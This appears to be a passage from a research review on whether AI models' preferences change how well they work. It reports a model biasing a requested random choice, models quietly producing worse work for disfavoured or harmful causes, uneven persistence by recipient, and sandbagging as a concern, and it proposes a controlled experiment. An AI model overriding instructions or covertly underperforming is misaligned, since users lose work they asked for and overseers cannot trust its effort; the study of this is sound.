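This is one of the clearest cases of a preference overriding an instruction. The friends asked for a random choice, so a biased one was worse by their own standard, even if they enjoyed the activity. But many of the unpopular activities were dangerous or morally controversial, so caution could explain part of the bias. For Claude Opus 4.8 at one setting, ratings of what would be good for the user predicted its choices better than its own preferences did. Repeating the test with safe, uncontroversial pairs, such as a ramen crawl and a trip to an observatory, would show how much of the bias comes from taste alone.

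### What the longer tasks could have missed

Slama and colleagues also tested models on *agentic* tasks, which involve several steps and tools such as web search. They used 53 tasks from GAIA, a test for general assistants, and 16 from Cybench, a set of computer security puzzles. Each model attempted every task five times for each of its five most preferred and five least preferred entities. That makes 2,650 attempts per model on GAIA and 800 on Cybench. Preference had no statistically significant effect for any model on either test.

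How large an effect could this have missed? Suppose a model succeeds with probability *p* and makes *n* attempts for each group of entities. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the difference must be about

$$\delta \approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Here *n* is 1,325 for GAIA and 400 for Cybench. The formula gives about 4 percentage points for GAIA and 8 for Cybench if the model solves 80% of the tasks, and about 5 and 10 if it solves half. These are rough estimates because they treat repeated attempts at one puzzle as independent. Both groups contained the same puzzles, which makes the comparison more precise, but 16 puzzles is a small number to generalise from.

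An agent given 1,000 jobs for a client it disfavoured could therefore fail 40 more of them than it otherwise would, and this test would often miss a difference of that size. The test had almost no chance of detecting a difference as small as the 0.6 points on BoolQ. Detecting it at an 80% success rate would take about 70,000 attempts per group. Slama and colleagues acknowledge that the test was too small to detect small effects.

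### Preferences over entities and preferences over work

For questions about aesthetic preference, the study's main limitation is that the preferences it covers are about who benefits from the work. The models did the same work for every entity, so the study doesn't test whether a model does worse on a spreadsheet than on a poem. One-word answers to BoolQ questions are also too short to show stylistic preferences, such as a favourite metaphor.

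In the original abstract, Slama and colleagues describe preference-driven behaviour as a possible precondition for sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. In the revised abstract, they add that they did not directly measure sandbagging. They published the study in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* with the suitably limited conclusion that preferences reliably predict advice but not task performance.

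Zhou and Ackerman (2026) examined effort and quality more directly by offering models a favoured or disfavoured outcome as a reward for good writing. On one of the tasks, writing reports on technical incidents, blind judges preferred the report written for the favoured outcome 52.7% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from 50%. Larger differences in preference didn't produce larger differences in quality, and neither did letting the models reason before they wrote essays.

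The same judges did find worse work when success would fund something harmful. Texts written for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons with texts written for a competition with no sponsor, and only 29.9% when the texts were summaries of grant proposals. Zhou and Ackerman had already removed open refusals. Safety training probably explains this better than taste, but the result shows that a model can agree to do a task and then do it less well, which a check for refusals alone would miss.

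Nahum and colleagues changed how motivating a task sounded by adding a sentence before it. Calling the task meaningless or futile reduced the judged effort and quality of the work, while encouraging sentences had mixed effects. This is better evidence than their correlation between motivation and quality, because the task stayed the same. But the sentence about futility included the words "there is no point in trying hard", so a model that then tries less hard may just be following a hint from the user.

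An exploratory experiment on persistence had a different result. Betley and colleagues told models to send a small amount of Bitcoin to a recipient, using a tool that always returned an error. They ran this 50 times per recipient and counted the attempts each model made before giving up, excluding refusals. Models made more attempts for recipients they said they liked, with a correlation of 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

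Those correlations are based on no more than 17 recipients per model, including one that the model chose. With so few, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant, and only Claude's clearly does. No attempt could succeed, so making more attempts did not mean doing better work. In one run, Claude tried three times, confirmed that no money had left the wallet and asked the user what to do next, which is what many users would want.

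Preference might still matter when a tool keeps failing, as in this experiment, because the model has to decide when to stop trying. Translation doesn't require that decision, since it ends when the text does. If the model gave up after three attempts for a recipient it disliked, and the fifth would have worked, the recipient could lose money.

### An experiment on the work itself

None of these studies varies how appealing a task is while keeping its difficulty the same, and then grades the result. Wang and colleagues found that models prefer technical jobs to real estate, but they measured only which tasks the models chose. *Social Priors* (2026) comes closer to a suitable design, with 30 creative and 30 tedious tasks presented in frames that differ only in who benefits. But it also measures choice rather than quality, and in one frame the model is told that nobody will read the result.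 That frame would be a poor test of quality because it gives the model a sensible reason to take less care.

A better approach would be to change a task's subject but keep its structure. For example, a scheduling puzzle with twelve events, four rooms and nine rules could be about festivals on an invented planet in one version and flat viewings for a letting agent in the other, with the same numbers, rules and length. Claude would probably favour the planet, given which tasks it tends to choose, but the tester should check this by offering both versions many times, in both orders, with "no preference" as an option. Only puzzles with a clear favourite would go into the main test.

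In a new conversation, the model would then get one version, with no mention of a choice. The instruction would always be to produce a valid schedule and then explain in plain language how someone can check it. A program could verify the schedule. People could grade the explanation by using it to find a mistake the tester had deliberately added to a copy of the schedule.

The graders shouldn't know which version they are reading, so the tester would replace "festival" and "viewing" with "event" before grading. This matters even more if the graders are language models. When Betley and colleagues had AI agents pick the best of several answers, the agents favoured those labelled as coming from more capable models, even though the same model had written them all.

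Even with identical rules, one version might be easier. Models may have seen thousands of viewing schedules in training and no calendars for this planet. One solution is to find two models with opposite preferences. Let $F$ be a model's score on the version it favours and $D$ its score on the other, and average the difference over both models:

$$\frac{(F_1 - D_1) + (F_2 - D_2)}{2}$$

If the planet version is easier for both models by the same amount, this raises the difference for the model that prefers the planet and lowers it equally for the other, so it cancels out in the average. Suppose the first model prefers the planet and solves 86% of the planet puzzles and 80% of the viewing puzzles, while the second prefers viewings and solves 83% of each. The differences are 6 and 0 points, so the estimated effect of preference is their average, 3 points. The planet version is also 3 points easier.

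Suitable pairs of models may be hard to find, because Wang and colleagues found that models' tastes are fairly similar. The tester could instead give one model different preferences in its instructions, as the researchers did when they told Gemma that it hated cheese. But a model playing a character who hates letting agents might do the job badly as part of the role, so two models with different preferences of their own would be better.

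The tester should also include a third condition that adds a strong request for effort to the disfavoured version. Zhou and Ackerman's judges clearly noticed the improvement from such requests. If the graders here noticed no improvement, finding no difference between the planet and the viewings would mean little. Refusals and unfinished schedules should both count as failures, because either leaves the letting agent without a complete schedule.

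The experiment would have to be large. If the models succeed around 80% of the time, detecting a difference of 2 percentage points takes about 6,300 answers per version for each model, while 1,000 would be enough to detect a 5-point difference. Several hundred different puzzles with a few answers each would be better than a handful of puzzles repeated hundreds of times, since a preference might affect some kinds of puzzle and not others.

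Some tasks should also let the model decide when it has done enough. For example, the model could have forty booking records to check one at a time, with nothing to stop it from skipping the last ten. If the results on persistence apply here, a preference might affect the number of records it checks even when its schedules are equally good.

Lower scores on the viewings would show that preference affects the quality of work, but not necessarily that the model's style caused the drop. A model that puts two viewings in the same room may just have been careless. To detect distortion from style, the graders should also count invented details and extended metaphors, and see whether answers with more of them are harder to check. If the model turns the letting agent's schedule into a story about a haunted flat and the graders miss the planted mistake more often, its taste has probably made the work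 worse.
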